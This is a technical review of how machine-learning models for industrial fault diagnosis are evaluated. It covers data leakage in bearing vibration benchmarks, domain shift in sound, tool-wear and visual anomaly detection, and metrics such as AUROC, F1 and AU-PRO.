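
The oldest of the three datasets described here comes from Case Western Reserve University. According to the university's *Bearing Data Center*, researchers used sparks to erode small pits, 0.007 to 0.040 inches across, into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They then ran the bearings in a two-horsepower motor at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower, with the speed falling from 1,797 to 1,720 rpm as the load rose. Accelerometers recorded the vibration at both ends of the motor. The dataset's weakness is that it has only one healthy configuration, with one good bearing at each end. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any division of those healthy recordings therefore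 leaks information between the training and test data.

*Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Paderborn dataset, which covers 32 bearings: six healthy ones, 12 that the researchers damaged with tools, and 14 that wore out in accelerated life tests under high load and with thin oil. Each bearing ran at four settings. The basic setting was 1,500 rpm, a torque of 0.7 newton metres and a radial force of 1,000 newtons, and each of the others lowered one of these values. The team made 20 four-second recordings per setting, or 80 per bearing. The data also allow a test of whether tool-made damage can stand in for real damage. When the researchers trained on tool-made damage and tested on real damage, their best method reached 75% accuracy from vibration.

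For the Ottawa dataset, described in *University of Ottawa constant load and speed rolling-element bearing vibration*, Sehri, Dumond and Bouchard (2023) ran 20 bearings to failure at 1,750 rpm. Five developed faults in the inner ring, five in the outer ring, five in the balls, and five in the cage that holds the balls apart. The researchers recorded each bearing for ten seconds in good condition, again with a developing fault and again with a full fault, for 60 recordings in all. Because each bearing appears both healthy and damaged, a model can't tell its condition just by recognising the bearing.

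### How common leakage is

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing diagnosis. They drew ten at random from suitable papers in a leading journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, and added eight from elsewhere. Eight of the 18 split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, usually load, and one did not explain its split. None described a split that kept the bearings used for training out of the test data. Seventeen reported results of 97% or more, including five at 100%, and the other reported more than 94%. The sample is too small, and too much of it was hand-picked, to show precisely how common each kind of split is across the field.

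Earlier reviews found much the same. Vieira and colleagues cite one in which 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data had test designs open to this kind of bias. Wheat and colleagues, in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2024), looked at 55 studies on the Paderborn data. They judged that ten were probably affected and only six dealt with the problem properly, which leaves 39 in neither group.

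Researchers also disagree about how to correct improper separation of test and training data. In *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (2024), Matania and colleagues describe the problem as fairly widespread and recommend keeping different fault sizes apart. Vieira and colleagues reply that this works for the Case Western and Paderborn data, where each bearing has a fault of only one size, but not for the Ottawa data, where the fault in a bearing grows.

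### A simulation with a known limit

Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, to show how leakage produces impossible scores. Each bearing has 40 samples, and each sample has 51 features. Three features depend on the fault, averaging 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. Each of the other 48 identifies one bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every feature.

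The identifying features are of no help with a new bearing. The best possible method is to average the three fault features and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75, halfway between the classes. Averaging three features reduces the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold lies 1.30 standard deviations from the mean of either class. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

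best accuracy = Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 90.3%

When the researchers tested the models on new samples from the training bearings, accuracy exceeded this limit. The models had learned which bearings were faulty, so they could classify a new sample by recognizing the bearing it came from.

The leak also changed which model looked better. Logistic regression uses all 51 features at once and can memorise many bearings. The alternative, a small decision tree, checks at most three conditions per sample, so it can't memorise many. Logistic regression did better in the leaky test, on bearings it had been trained on, but the tree was more accurate on new bearings once the training data included at least four bearings.

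### One trained model, several test sets

In the 2024 paper by Wheat and colleagues, accuracy dropped by more than 40% depending on the split. But holding back whole bearings for the test leaves fewer for training, so a lower score might partly reflect less varied training data. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model once and changing only the test set. They used a convolutional neural network, a common type of model for signals and images, and measured AUROC as a percentage averaged over the fault types.

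On the Ottawa data, the researchers trained the network on three bearings of each fault type, leaving out all the full-fault recordings and the last 20% of each remaining recording. The fair test used the other two bearings of each type. For the second test, they replaced some of the full-fault recordings in that test set with full-fault recordings from the training bearings. The third test used the 20% held out from the training recordings.

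On the Paderborn data, the network trained on three of the four settings, 15 of the 20 repeated runs, and the first three-quarters of each recording. The leaky tests used the remaining data from the training bearings. On the Case Western data, each network trained on three recordings, one per fault type, at a single load and fault size. The table gives the results for raw vibration signals.

| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
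|---|---|---|---|
| From other bearings | 87.3% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
| From training bearings, in another condition | 90.2% | 86.9% | 100% |
| From training bearings, repeated run | – | 98.6% | – |
| Held-back part of training recordings | 99.9% | 98.6% | 100% |

For Ottawa, "another condition" means a more severe fault, and the gain is small, likely for at least two reasons. Full faults make up only a third of the test recordings, so most of the test still came from unfamiliar bearings. The training data also included recordings of the bearings with full faults from when they were in good condition.

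In the Paderborn results, the network was barely better than chance on new bearings. It scored 32.6 points higher on familiar bearings at a new setting, and 44.3 points higher on repeated runs. It did as well on repeated runs as on the remaining parts of the training recordings, so a fresh recording of the same bearing is not an independent test.

Leakage also made the wrong form of input look best. On Paderborn bearings left out of training, the envelope spectrum, which brings out the rate of the knocks, reached 77.0% and the ordinary spectrum 61.3%. When the data were split by operating condition instead, the ordinary spectrum scored higher, at 92.3% compared with 87.8% for the envelope spectrum.

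The researchers examined the internal features of a network trained on Case Western data. The features it relied on most were similar in all recordings of the same bearing, whatever the load, but often differed in other bearings with the same fault. The network had a perfect AUROC for bearings in its training data when tested at other loads. On other bearings, its AUROC was 94.8% for inner-ring faults but only 53.9% for outer-ring faults.

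### Scores on unfamiliar bearings

The networks in those tests used fixed settings. In separate experiments, Vieira and colleagues tuned their models on a few splits by bearing and tested them on 100 others. Some bearings appeared in both stages, so the scores may be slightly too high, as the researchers acknowledge. From the Paderborn dataset, they used only healthy bearings and ones with real damage. From the Case Western dataset, they dropped the all-healthy configuration and took healthy signals from the undamaged end of the motor in the fault experiments. They trained on one end and tested on the other. They also added a dataset from Hanoi with 33 bearings, many with two faults at once.

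| Dataset | Neural network, best input | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Paderborn | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| Case Western | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Hanoi | 76.9% | 80.5% |

The random forest used features designed by engineers, such as vibration strength and the height of the peaks at the fault frequencies. It beat the neural network on two of the four datasets. Vieira and colleagues suspect that deep learning's apparent superiority in this field comes partly from tests with data leakage, which favour models that can memorise.

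The false alarm rate is the share of bearings without a given fault that are flagged as having it. With the threshold set to catch 90% of faults, the Ottawa network had a false alarm rate of 7% to 9% for inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults, and 46% for cage faults. On the Paderborn data, the rates were 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults, and few plants could work with a rate as high as 60%.

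Training on more bearings improved results on every dataset. For Ottawa, the researchers trained on one, two, three or four bearings of each fault type and adjusted the length of training so that each network processed about the same number of examples. The average AUROC still rose with the number of bearings. For a plant, 20 recordings from each of ten bearings are therefore probably more useful for training than 200 from one. However, bearings used for training cannot be used for testing, and a test score based on one or two bearings per fault is unreliable.

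Separating training and test data by bearing does not rule out every shortcut. Little argued in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that separating medical data by patient similarly leaves an important problem unsolved. The Ottawa data contain two possible shortcuts. Sehri and colleagues changed the bearing model after the first five tests, the ones with inner-ring faults, and recorded ball faults without the 400-newton load used for the rest. A detector that only recognised the first bearing model would rank every inner-ring fault above the 45 healthy recordings from the other model and level with the five healthy recordings from the first. It would reach an AUROC of 95% without using any sign of a fault. It is unclear whether the network did this. Outer-ring faults offer neither shortcut, and the network detected them about as well, with an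 AUROC above 96%.

Some published results contradict this pessimism. Lessmeier and colleagues also used different bearings for training and testing, with three per class for training and two for testing, and reported 98.3% accuracy on vibration signals. Two later studies, which apparently also used strict splits of the Paderborn data, reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues tried to reproduce these results but could not.

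The reason is unknown, but the experiments differed in several ways. Lessmeier and colleagues tested ten combinations of bearings and reported 1,200 test results, or 20 per bearing, which suggests that they used only one of the four operating settings. Vieira and colleagues used all four settings and 100 combinations, and their scores varied widely between combinations. Lessmeier and colleagues also selected the features that best separated the classes, using the cut-off that gave the best results. They do not state whether they included the test bearings in that selection, which would have leaked information about the test data into training. The algorithm mattered too, since a neural network reached only 44.2% on the same split.

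### When a split by condition is fair

Splitting data by operating condition is a valid test when the model will be used on the same equipment it was trained on. Suppose a paper mill wants to keep a fan with a slightly damaged bearing running until the next planned stop. The engineers have labelled recordings of this bearing at two speeds and need to know whether the model will still recognise the damage at a third. A split by speed is the right test, and relying on the bearing's own pattern is not leakage because that pattern will also be available in use. The same is true of a soft sensor that serves one reactor and learns from that reactor's history.

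This defence holds only if the same part stays in place and its labelled history is available. Once the mill fits a new bearing, the history describes the old one, and the relevant Paderborn figure is 54.3% instead of 86.9%. Maintenance teams replace bearings routinely, so most claims about bearing diagnosis need to be tested with a split by part.

Even for a part that stays installed, the Case Western and Paderborn data are of limited use, because each bearing in them has a single label. The main purpose of monitoring is to detect when a healthy bearing becomes faulty, and a model that has memorised the old label will keep classifying the bearing as healthy. Engineers can test for this with the Ottawa data by training on a bearing's healthy recordings and testing on its later, faulty ones. Vieira and colleagues do not count this as leakage, because recognising the bearing no longer leads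 to the right answer.

A plant that both replaces bearings and varies their speed needs a test with bearings and speeds that are absent from the training data. Researchers can also fix the combinations of training and test data in advance so that others can compare results. Jachymczyk and Lalik do this with six scenarios in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*.

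## Fault diagnosis when load, speed, sensor or machine changes

A diagnostic model may cope with one kind of change and fail completely at another, so researchers need to test each kind separately. Jachymczyk, Lalik and Knap did this for bearings. In each of six scenarios, they trained models on some recordings from the Case Western or Paderborn data and tested them on others that differed in a specified way.

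The researchers compared two families of models. The classical models were logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and k-nearest neighbours (which predicts a label from those of the most similar training examples). They received features designed by engineers, such as vibration strength and the centre of the vibration spectrum. The deep models were four neural networks that worked on the raw signal or on spectra computed from it. The researchers ran the final deep models three times from different random starting points (seeds), and the classical models once.

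The table gives the best macro-F1 of each family. The chance score is one divided by the number of classes, which is the macro-F1 expected from guessing each class as often as it occurs.

| What changed | Classes | Chance | Classical | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (Case Western) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Sampling rate (Case Western) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Fault size (Case Western) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.401 | 0.512 |
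| Speed (Paderborn) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.491 | 0.537 |
| Tool-made to natural damage (Paderborn) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| Bearings (Paderborn) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.355 | 0.326 |

Only the load test comes close to a perfect score. The best result for natural damage is 46% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 38% for speed and 14% for new bearings. XGBoost scored below chance when the sampling rate changed. Its macro-F1 of 0.233 suggests that it assigned most recordings to one or two classes, since a model that assigns every recording to the same class, out of three equally common ones, scores only 0.17.

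### Load and speed

Jachymczyk and Lalik conclude from the load result that a change of load is a fairly mild shift. But the same bearings appear in training and testing, so the models may have recognised the bearings, as Vieira and colleagues found on the same data. The speed also changed very little, from 1,797, 1,772 and 1,750 rpm in the training recordings to 1,730 rpm in the test recordings. If an outer-ring fault appears at 3.6 times the shaft frequency, its main peak moves from 105.0 Hz at 1,750 rpm to 103.8 Hz at 1,730 rpm. That 1.2 Hz shift is well below the roughly 6 Hz needed to separate two frequencies in the models' windows of 2,048 readings, taken at 12,000 readings a second.

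The Paderborn test involved a much larger change. All the training recordings were made at 1,500 rpm and the test recordings at 900 rpm, which would lower the frequency of the same fault from 90 Hz to 54 Hz. Each window also covered 40% fewer turns of the shaft. Training and testing again used the same bearings, but this time the best score was only 0.537. The researchers did not rescale the signals by shaft speed, so the result does not show how well a model would perform with that correction.

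Vieira and colleagues reported a seemingly much better result, an AUROC of up to 92.3% on familiar Paderborn bearings at a new setting. The two results may be compatible, because F1, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. At a lower speed, damaged bearings may still vibrate more than healthy ones but fall below the threshold that the model learned at the higher speed. In that case, the plant might need only a new threshold.

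### Sampling rate

The Case Western data include recordings of drive-end faults at 12,000 and 48,000 readings a second. Jachymczyk and Lalik trained on the slower recordings and tested on the faster ones without converting either to the other's rate. Every window held 2,048 readings, which last 171 milliseconds at the lower rate and 43 at the higher. At 1,750 rpm, the shaft turns five times during a training window but little more than once during a test window.

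A network that receives raw readings has no information about the time between them. A resonance at 3,000 Hz repeats every four readings in the training data but every 16 in the test data, as a 750 Hz resonance would in the training data. Features computed from the spectrum can change too, because the faster recordings contain frequencies up to 24,000 Hz and the slower ones only up to 6,000 Hz.

Engineers could probably avoid part of this failure by filtering out everything above 6,000 Hz and then keeping every fourth reading. The low scores are a good reason to check the sampling rate after replacing a recording device, but they are weak evidence that a new device makes diagnosis difficult after this conversion.

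### New damage and new bearings

For the fault-size test, the researchers trained on pits 0.007 and 0.014 inches across and tested on pits 0.021 inches across. Both this test and the one on natural damage changed the bearing as well as the damage.

Surprisingly, the models did better on natural damage than in the test that changed only the bearings. One likely reason is that the new-bearing test held back just four bearings, one per class. If a model classifies two of them perfectly and mistakes the other two for either of those classes, its macro-F1 is between 0.33 and 0.38, about what the best models scored. Getting a third bearing right would raise it to 0.67. A different choice of bearings could therefore have changed the result a great deal, so the order of difficulty in the table is uncertain. The number of classes also differs, since the natural-damage test left out one of the four.

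The scores also depend on picking the right model. Logistic regression was the best classical model on natural damage and on new bearings, but it scored 0.197 when the speed changed, which is below chance. The table shows whichever model did best on the test recordings, but a plant would have to choose a model before it had any labelled recordings from the new conditions.

Deep models scored higher than classical ones in five of the six scenarios, but two of these leads are negligible. On natural damage, the deep model led by 0.003, while its score had a standard deviation of 0.050 across three seeds. The deep models' three-seed averages never exceeded the single-run scores used to select them, as expected, since a model chosen for its best run has probably had some luck. The classical scores come from single runs and were not checked this way. Jachymczyk and Lalik left adaptation methods,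 which adjust a model using data from the new conditions, for future work.

### Simple features against deep networks

Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025) compared the two families more broadly in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*. They used seven classification tasks, each with readings from a single sensor, and tested every model twice. The first test split the examples at random, and the second left out one group at a time, such as all recordings at one load.

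Their classical approach extracts features from the signal, selects the most useful ones and uses them for classification. They tried every combination of seven extraction methods, five selection methods and two classifiers, or 70 per task. They compared these with four kinds of neural network, using an automatic search to find good settings.

In the random test, all models were nearly perfect on five of the seven tasks, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. The table shows the results when the researchers left out groups.

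| Task | Group left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic system, valve condition | One of three cooler states | 97%, classical approach best |
| Hydraulic system, accumulator pressure | One of three cooler states | 85%, classical approach best |
| Carbon-fibre plate, intact or damaged | One of four damage positions | Classical approach best |
| Case Western bearings, fault type | One of four loads | Nearly perfect for some models, a network slightly ahead |
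| Paderborn bearings, healthy or faulty | One of four operating settings | A network slightly ahead |
| Gas sensor, naphthalene concentration | One of three ethanol levels | A network slightly ahead |
| Electromechanical axis, five stages of wear | One of four devices | All models close to chance, which is 20% |

The paper's abstract reports four wins for the classical approach, but its results section lists only the three in the table. Either way, the classical approach was at least competitive on every task except the axis, where no approach worked.

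Goodarzi and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which have few classes and few examples. The useful information is also often in a small part of the signal. Among the best classical models, 44% used fewer than 20 features. The best model for the hydraulic valve used four, mostly from the moment when the valve switches. Engineers know that this is the only part of the pressure signal that the valve affects, so they have a reason to trust the model beyond its test score. To find which part of the signal a network relied on, the researchers had to cover parts of it and observe how the output changed. This pointed to a similar region, but its exact position depended on how much of the signal they covered at a time.

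The comparison was not entirely fair to the networks, because the researchers limited each training run to 60 seconds. It may also overstate the accuracy of the classical approach, since the paper reports the best of 70 combinations, apparently chosen using the same scores it reports. On the two hydraulic tasks, the best and worst combinations differed by about 60 percentage points in accuracy, so engineers who pick one at random could get results far below 97% or 85%. A sensible approach is to choose a combination by leave-one-group-out testing, then run a final test on a condition not used to make the choice.

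The high scores apply to different plants in different ways. The bearing tests held out loads or settings instead of bearings, so their results apply only to bearings with a labelled history. The hydraulic tests all used one test rig, which reasonably represents a plant that monitors one machine while its cooler deteriorates. Only the axis test tested whether a model works on another device. It also had by far the most data, but its 11,666 recordings came from only four devices, and the number of recordings did not make up for the small number of machines.

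### Unfamiliar machines and their sounds

All these models learned from labelled faults, which a plant with a new machine does not have. Since 2020, the research competition DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) has included a task on this problem. Teams receive recordings of normal machine sounds and build a detector that gives a high anomaly score to sounds from faulty machines.

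Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025) set out the rules of the challenge in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*. For each type of machine, teams get 990 normal clips from the source domain and only ten from the target domain, where the speed, load, microphone position or background noise may differ. The test clips come from both domains but are not labelled by domain, and teams must use the same threshold for both. Teams can develop their methods on seven types of machine with labelled test clips. The organisers then rank them on other types, for which teams get normal clips but no examples of faults, so they cannot adjust their detectors to the faults in the final test.

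The ranking combines three numbers for each type of machine. Two are AUROCs, one comparing the anomalous clips with normal clips from the source domain and the other comparing them with normal clips from the target domain. The third, the partial AUROC, only considers false positive rates up to 10%, because a detector with more false alarms would be of little use. The official score is the harmonic mean of all these numbers, which is lower than the ordinary average when performance is uneven. For 80% and 40%, for example, it is 53% rather than 60%.

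The organisers also provide a simple baseline detector, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses a sound's spectrum and then reconstructs it. Because it is trained only on normal sounds, it should reconstruct faulty ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. One version uses the plain error. The other accounts for how errors normally vary in each domain and uses whichever domain fits better.

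For the fan in the 2025 development data, the plain version of the detector had an AUROC of 71.0% in the source domain but only 38.8% in the target domain. Under the new conditions, a normal fan got a higher anomaly score than a faulty one in about 61% of comparisons, because the detector reacted more to the change in conditions than to the faults.

The rules on extra data differ from year to year. In 2025, teams also received 100 clips per machine type of either the machine without background noise or the noise without the machine, which a plant could record during a stop. The DCASE (2025) rules also allowed them to train on data from earlier competitions. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting for plants that can't make such recordings but can install a second microphone. Every clip has two channels, one from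 a microphone near the machine and one from a microphone farther away, which picks up relatively more of the noise.

The table gives the official scores from the results published by DCASE (2025) and DCASE (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine types in the final test | 8 | 5 |
| Baseline, plain version | 54.4% | 59.8% |
| Baseline, version with separate domains | 56.5% | 54.8% |
| Winning team | 61.6% | 70.2% |
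| Second team | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Third team | 61.2% | 65.5% |

The winning score rose by almost nine points, but the machines were different and the teams had a second microphone, so the two years are not directly comparable. The lead over other teams in the same year is better evidence of progress. MERL (2026), the Mitsubishi Electric research laboratory that won, reports that 51 teams took part. *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 4* (Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winners trained networks on simulated two-channel recordings to recover the features of the clean sound, then looked for anomalies in the recovered features. The baseline does not use the second microphone.

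Nishida and colleagues found that, among the top 20 teams of 2025, success on familiar machines was a poor guide to success on new ones. In an extreme case from the official results, one entry had AUROCs between 67% and 94% on the seven development machines but came last, with an official score of 45.2% on the new ones. Even the winner of 2025 had very uneven results, with AUROCs of 90.2% on a screw feeder and 44.4% on a toy car, where the better baseline had 55.7%. The winner of 2026 was more consistent, ranging from 68.4% on an electric toothbrush to 88.6% on a blower and dust collector.

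Teams also struggled to do well in both domains. In 2025, 25 of the 35 teams beat the baselines on the target domain and six did so on the source domain, but only four did so on both. Among the top 20, teams that scored higher in one domain tended to score lower in the other. This may be because a detector that treats unfamiliar normal sounds as normal also misses some faults.

A plant needs decisions as well as scores, and the results for decisions are even weaker. The better 2025 baseline flagged every clip from all eight machines as anomalous, which gave it 100% recall but only 50% precision, because half the test clips were faulty. On a toy drone, the 2026 winner had 47% recall and 73% precision, which implies that it flagged about 17% of normal clips. If only one clip in 100 were faulty, as is more realistic for a plant, about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

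The competition is also only partly realistic. The machines include toys and household appliances, and the organisers recorded them in laboratories, adding noise from factories and suburbs. In a plant, neighbouring machines also change speed, and people move microphones. But an operator can listen to the same machine for months, which should make setting a threshold easier than with 1,000 short clips.

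### Tool wear

Models that estimate cutting-tool wear must handle both new tools and new cutting conditions, and the two are easily confused. *A Method for Predicting Tool Wear Under Different Milling Conditions* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of at least 0.991 on a public dataset when the training and test data came from the same tool, and between 0.895 and 0.960 on tools left out of training. If the spread of wear was similar in both tests, typical errors were two to four times as large on new tools. The cutting conditions were fixed in this cross-tool test, despite the paper's title.

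How researchers define wear stages can matter as much as the model. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) divides the life of three milling tools into three stages by the measured width of the worn strip on the cutting edge. When the researchers held out one tool at a time for testing and used only vibration data, macro-F1 was 55.9%, against 33% for guessing. Adding force and acoustic sensors raised it by less than one point. When they instead defined the stages by the number of passes the tool had made, using boundaries from an earlier study, the same method scored 92.0% with all the sensors.

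The higher score is less useful to a machine shop because the machine's controller can count passes without a learned model. The shop wants to know whether a particular tool has worn faster than usual. The three tools wore at very different rates, reaching the first boundary of 0.08 mm after 16, 18 and 69 passes. Late in its life, one tool also vibrated about two-thirds more strongly than the other two. According to the paper, this is the main reason vibration alone reached only 50.4%, even with the easier labels.

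Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Physics Monotone Score Transport for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested a change in workpiece material. A harder material can raise the cutting force even when the tool is new, so a model trained on a softer one may overestimate wear. They combine sensor features that rise with wear into a single score. They have no wear measurements for the new material, so they match its scores to those of the old material by rank. For example, they replace the median score for the new material with the median score for the old one, then use a curve fitted to the old material to convert this into millimetres of wear.

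In two transfers between materials, the average error was about 63% lower than with CORAL, a standard method that matches the correlations between sensor features in the two domains, and about 31% lower than with a model that includes some physics of cutting. These are large relative gains, but a shop would still need to compare the remaining error in millimetres with the wear at which it changes tools. Force readings carried most of the information, so a shop with only vibration sensors is unlikely to see the same improvement.

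Translating by rank also assumes that the tools used on both materials cover a similar range of wear. This assumption fails if a shop starts on a new material with fresh tools. The most worn of these nearly new tools would receive the same score as the most worn tool in the old data, and the shop might throw it away.

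## Visual inspection when lighting changes

A plant can bolt an inspection camera in place and shield it from daylight, so the images usually vary less than the signals from a machine that keeps changing speed. But lamps age, stray light gets in, and a knock can alter the camera's angle or focus. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, warn that such changes can make a detector reject good parts. Much of the research on this problem concerns anomaly detectors that learn only from photographs of good parts. Such photographs are easy to collect, whereas a plant can rarely list every possible defect before production starts.

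### Distance from the nearest good example

Many of these detectors use a memory bank, which is a store of examples of what good parts look like. They work in four steps:

1. A pretrained image network turns each small patch of a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its appearance.
2. The program stores the features of patches from good parts in the memory bank.
3. For each patch of a new part, it finds the most similar entry in the bank and computes the distance to it.
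4. It flags the patch if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The anomaly score of a new patch is the distance ‖z − m‖ between its features z and the nearest entry m in the bank. The detector in *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) divides each image into 256 patches with 384 features each, so 521 photographs of good parts produce a bank of 133,376 entries. An image's score is the average of its five largest patch scores.

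Suppose each patch has only two features, brightness and contrast. The bank holds the entries (100, 10) and (104, 12), and the threshold is 5. An ageing lamp then loses 15% of its light, which lowers both features by 15%.

| Patch | Features, regular light | Distance | Features, dim light | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (101, 11) | 1.4 | (85.9, 9.4) | 14.2 |
| Scratched | (95, 20) | 11.2 | (80.8, 17.0) | 20.5 |

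In dim light, the scratched patch still scores higher than the good one, so the AUROC on dim photographs alone would be perfect. But both patches exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold to 17 would separate them in dim light but miss the scratch in regular light. No single threshold works for both, because the good patch in dim light scores higher than the scratched one in regular light.

Even a small rise in a detector's scores can cause many false alarms. Suppose the scores of good parts follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector rejects any part that scores above 5. It will reject about one in 1,000 good parts. If dimmer light adds 2 to every score, it will reject about 160 in 1,000, and if it adds 3, 500 in 1,000. Where defects are rare, nearly all of the rejected parts will be good.

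Muhamath measured a jump in false alarms on photographs of bottles, using random image noise instead of dimmer light. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms on clean images, the detector rejected every good bottle once the noise was added.

### Scoring a map of defects

These detectors also produce a map of where the defects are, which helps staff trace the cause. Researchers judge the map by comparing it with outlines people drew around each defect.

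Pixel-level F1 is the F1 score calculated over pixels instead of parts. Evaluators usually pool the pixels of all test images, which gives large defects more weight. If a test contains a stain of 5,000 pixels and a scratch of 50, a detector that outlines the stain perfectly and misses the scratch has an F1 of 0.995. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the metric as giving equal weight to all defects regardless of size, but that isn't true when pixels are pooled. F1 also penalises loose outlines. Marking a scratch four pixels wide as six pixels wide gives an F1 of 0.80, although most inspectors would be satisfied with that outline.

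AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, gives every defect the same weight. At a given threshold, the per-region overlap is the share of each defect that the detector flags, averaged over all defects. For the stain and the scratch, this average is 50%. The curve plots the average at many thresholds against the false positive rate, which is the share of defect-free pixels flagged. AU-PRO is the area under this curve up to a chosen false positive rate, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 100%.

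A detector's score depends heavily on the chosen false-positive limit. A common limit is 30%, which allows 300,000 pixels to be wrongly flagged in a defect-free image of one million pixels. Newer work often uses 5%. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026), the same maps from one detector scored 54.9% with the 30% limit and 26.7% with the 5% limit.

AU-PRO does not depend on any one threshold, so a badly chosen threshold does not affect it. Such a threshold can lower pixel-level F1, which makes F1 a closer measure of how the system would perform in a plant.

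### From MVTec AD to MVTec AD 2

For years, the standard test was MVTec AD, a dataset from the machine-vision company MVTec with over 5,000 images of fifteen kinds of objects and textures. The test has become so easy that it barely distinguishes between good detectors. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) note in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the leading models are often less than one percentage point apart.

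A detector with a near-perfect score on MVTec AD can also miss many small defects. INP-Former has an image AUROC of 99.7% on this dataset. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested it with a threshold two standard deviations above the average anomaly score of good images, and it caught only 64% of the 250 images with the smallest defects. They apparently used one threshold for all fifteen categories, and a separate threshold for each would probably have given a better result.

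The images are also unusually tidy. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced only the backgrounds with random textures, popular detectors' scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, which sometimes changed their ranking. *ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printing defects from a factory floor, cites evidence that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so make detectors look more useful in industry than they are.

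The MVTec AD 2 dataset, released in March 2025, has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some are transparent or reflective, others lie in overlapping heaps, and some defects are extremely small. Every product appears under at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources. The training images show only defect-free products in regular light.

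MVTec publishes the defect outlines for a small test set but keeps them secret for the two main ones, so researchers have to upload their predicted defect maps to a server that computes the scores. One main set shows the parts in regular light. The other shows the same scenes under a mixture of lighting conditions, so a difference in score between the two reflects the lighting.

When the benchmark was released, even the best methods scored below 60% average AU-PRO. Scores depended on image size as well as lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera quote figures for the 5% limit in which the memory-bank detector PatchCore scored 41.9% in regular light and 35.8% in mixed light on images 512 pixels wide. On images half that width, it scored 28.8% and 26.0%. Halving the width lowered the score in regular light by 13 points, about twice the drop caused by the change of light at the larger size.

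### Progress since 2025

The table shows pixel-level F1, averaged over the eight products, for some of the detectors tested on the two hidden sets. ISVL won the 2025 round of an annual challenge on this data. SuperAD came fourth, and Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) developed it further in *SuperADD*, an entry for the 2026 round.

| Detector | Regular light | Mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
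| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (May 2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Nobody appears to have published higher scores since. Accuracy and robustness to lighting changes have both improved greatly. MSFlow lost 59% of its score when the lighting varied, compared with 4% for ISVL and 5% for SuperADD. Many of the 2025 entries were trained on artificially altered images, and Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues say this made the training data more varied.

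The rise from 3.7% to 57.4% probably overstates how much better detectors have become at finding defects. In regular light on the larger images, PatchCore's AU-PRO was nearly the same as EfficientAD's but its F1 was only a quarter as high, so its anomaly maps were probably much better than its threshold. SuperAD is also a memory-bank detector, but its developers used the defect outlines to choose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the public test set. A plant with only photographs of good parts could not choose a threshold this way.

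SuperADD sets its threshold without defect outlines. It fills the memory bank from seven-eighths of the training images, then computes a distance map for each of the rest. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these distances, multiplied by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Without the factor, the detector would flag about 5% of the area of normal images. Roming and colleagues found this rule more reliable than using a higher percentile, such as the 99th, possibly because a few odd patches can shift the 99th percentile more easily. But the held-out images were all taken in regular light, so the rule can't account for how far distances will rise in other light.

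To prepare for such a rise, SuperADD multiplies the pixel values of its training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 before filling the bank. In the example above, a copy of the entry (100, 10) at 0.85 times the brightness would be (85, 8.5). The good patch in dim light is 1.2 from this new entry and the scratched one is 9.5 from it, so the threshold of 5 separates them again. However, the detector would now pass a dark stain with features (86, 9) in regular light, because the stain is 14 from the nearest original entry but 1.1 from the new one.

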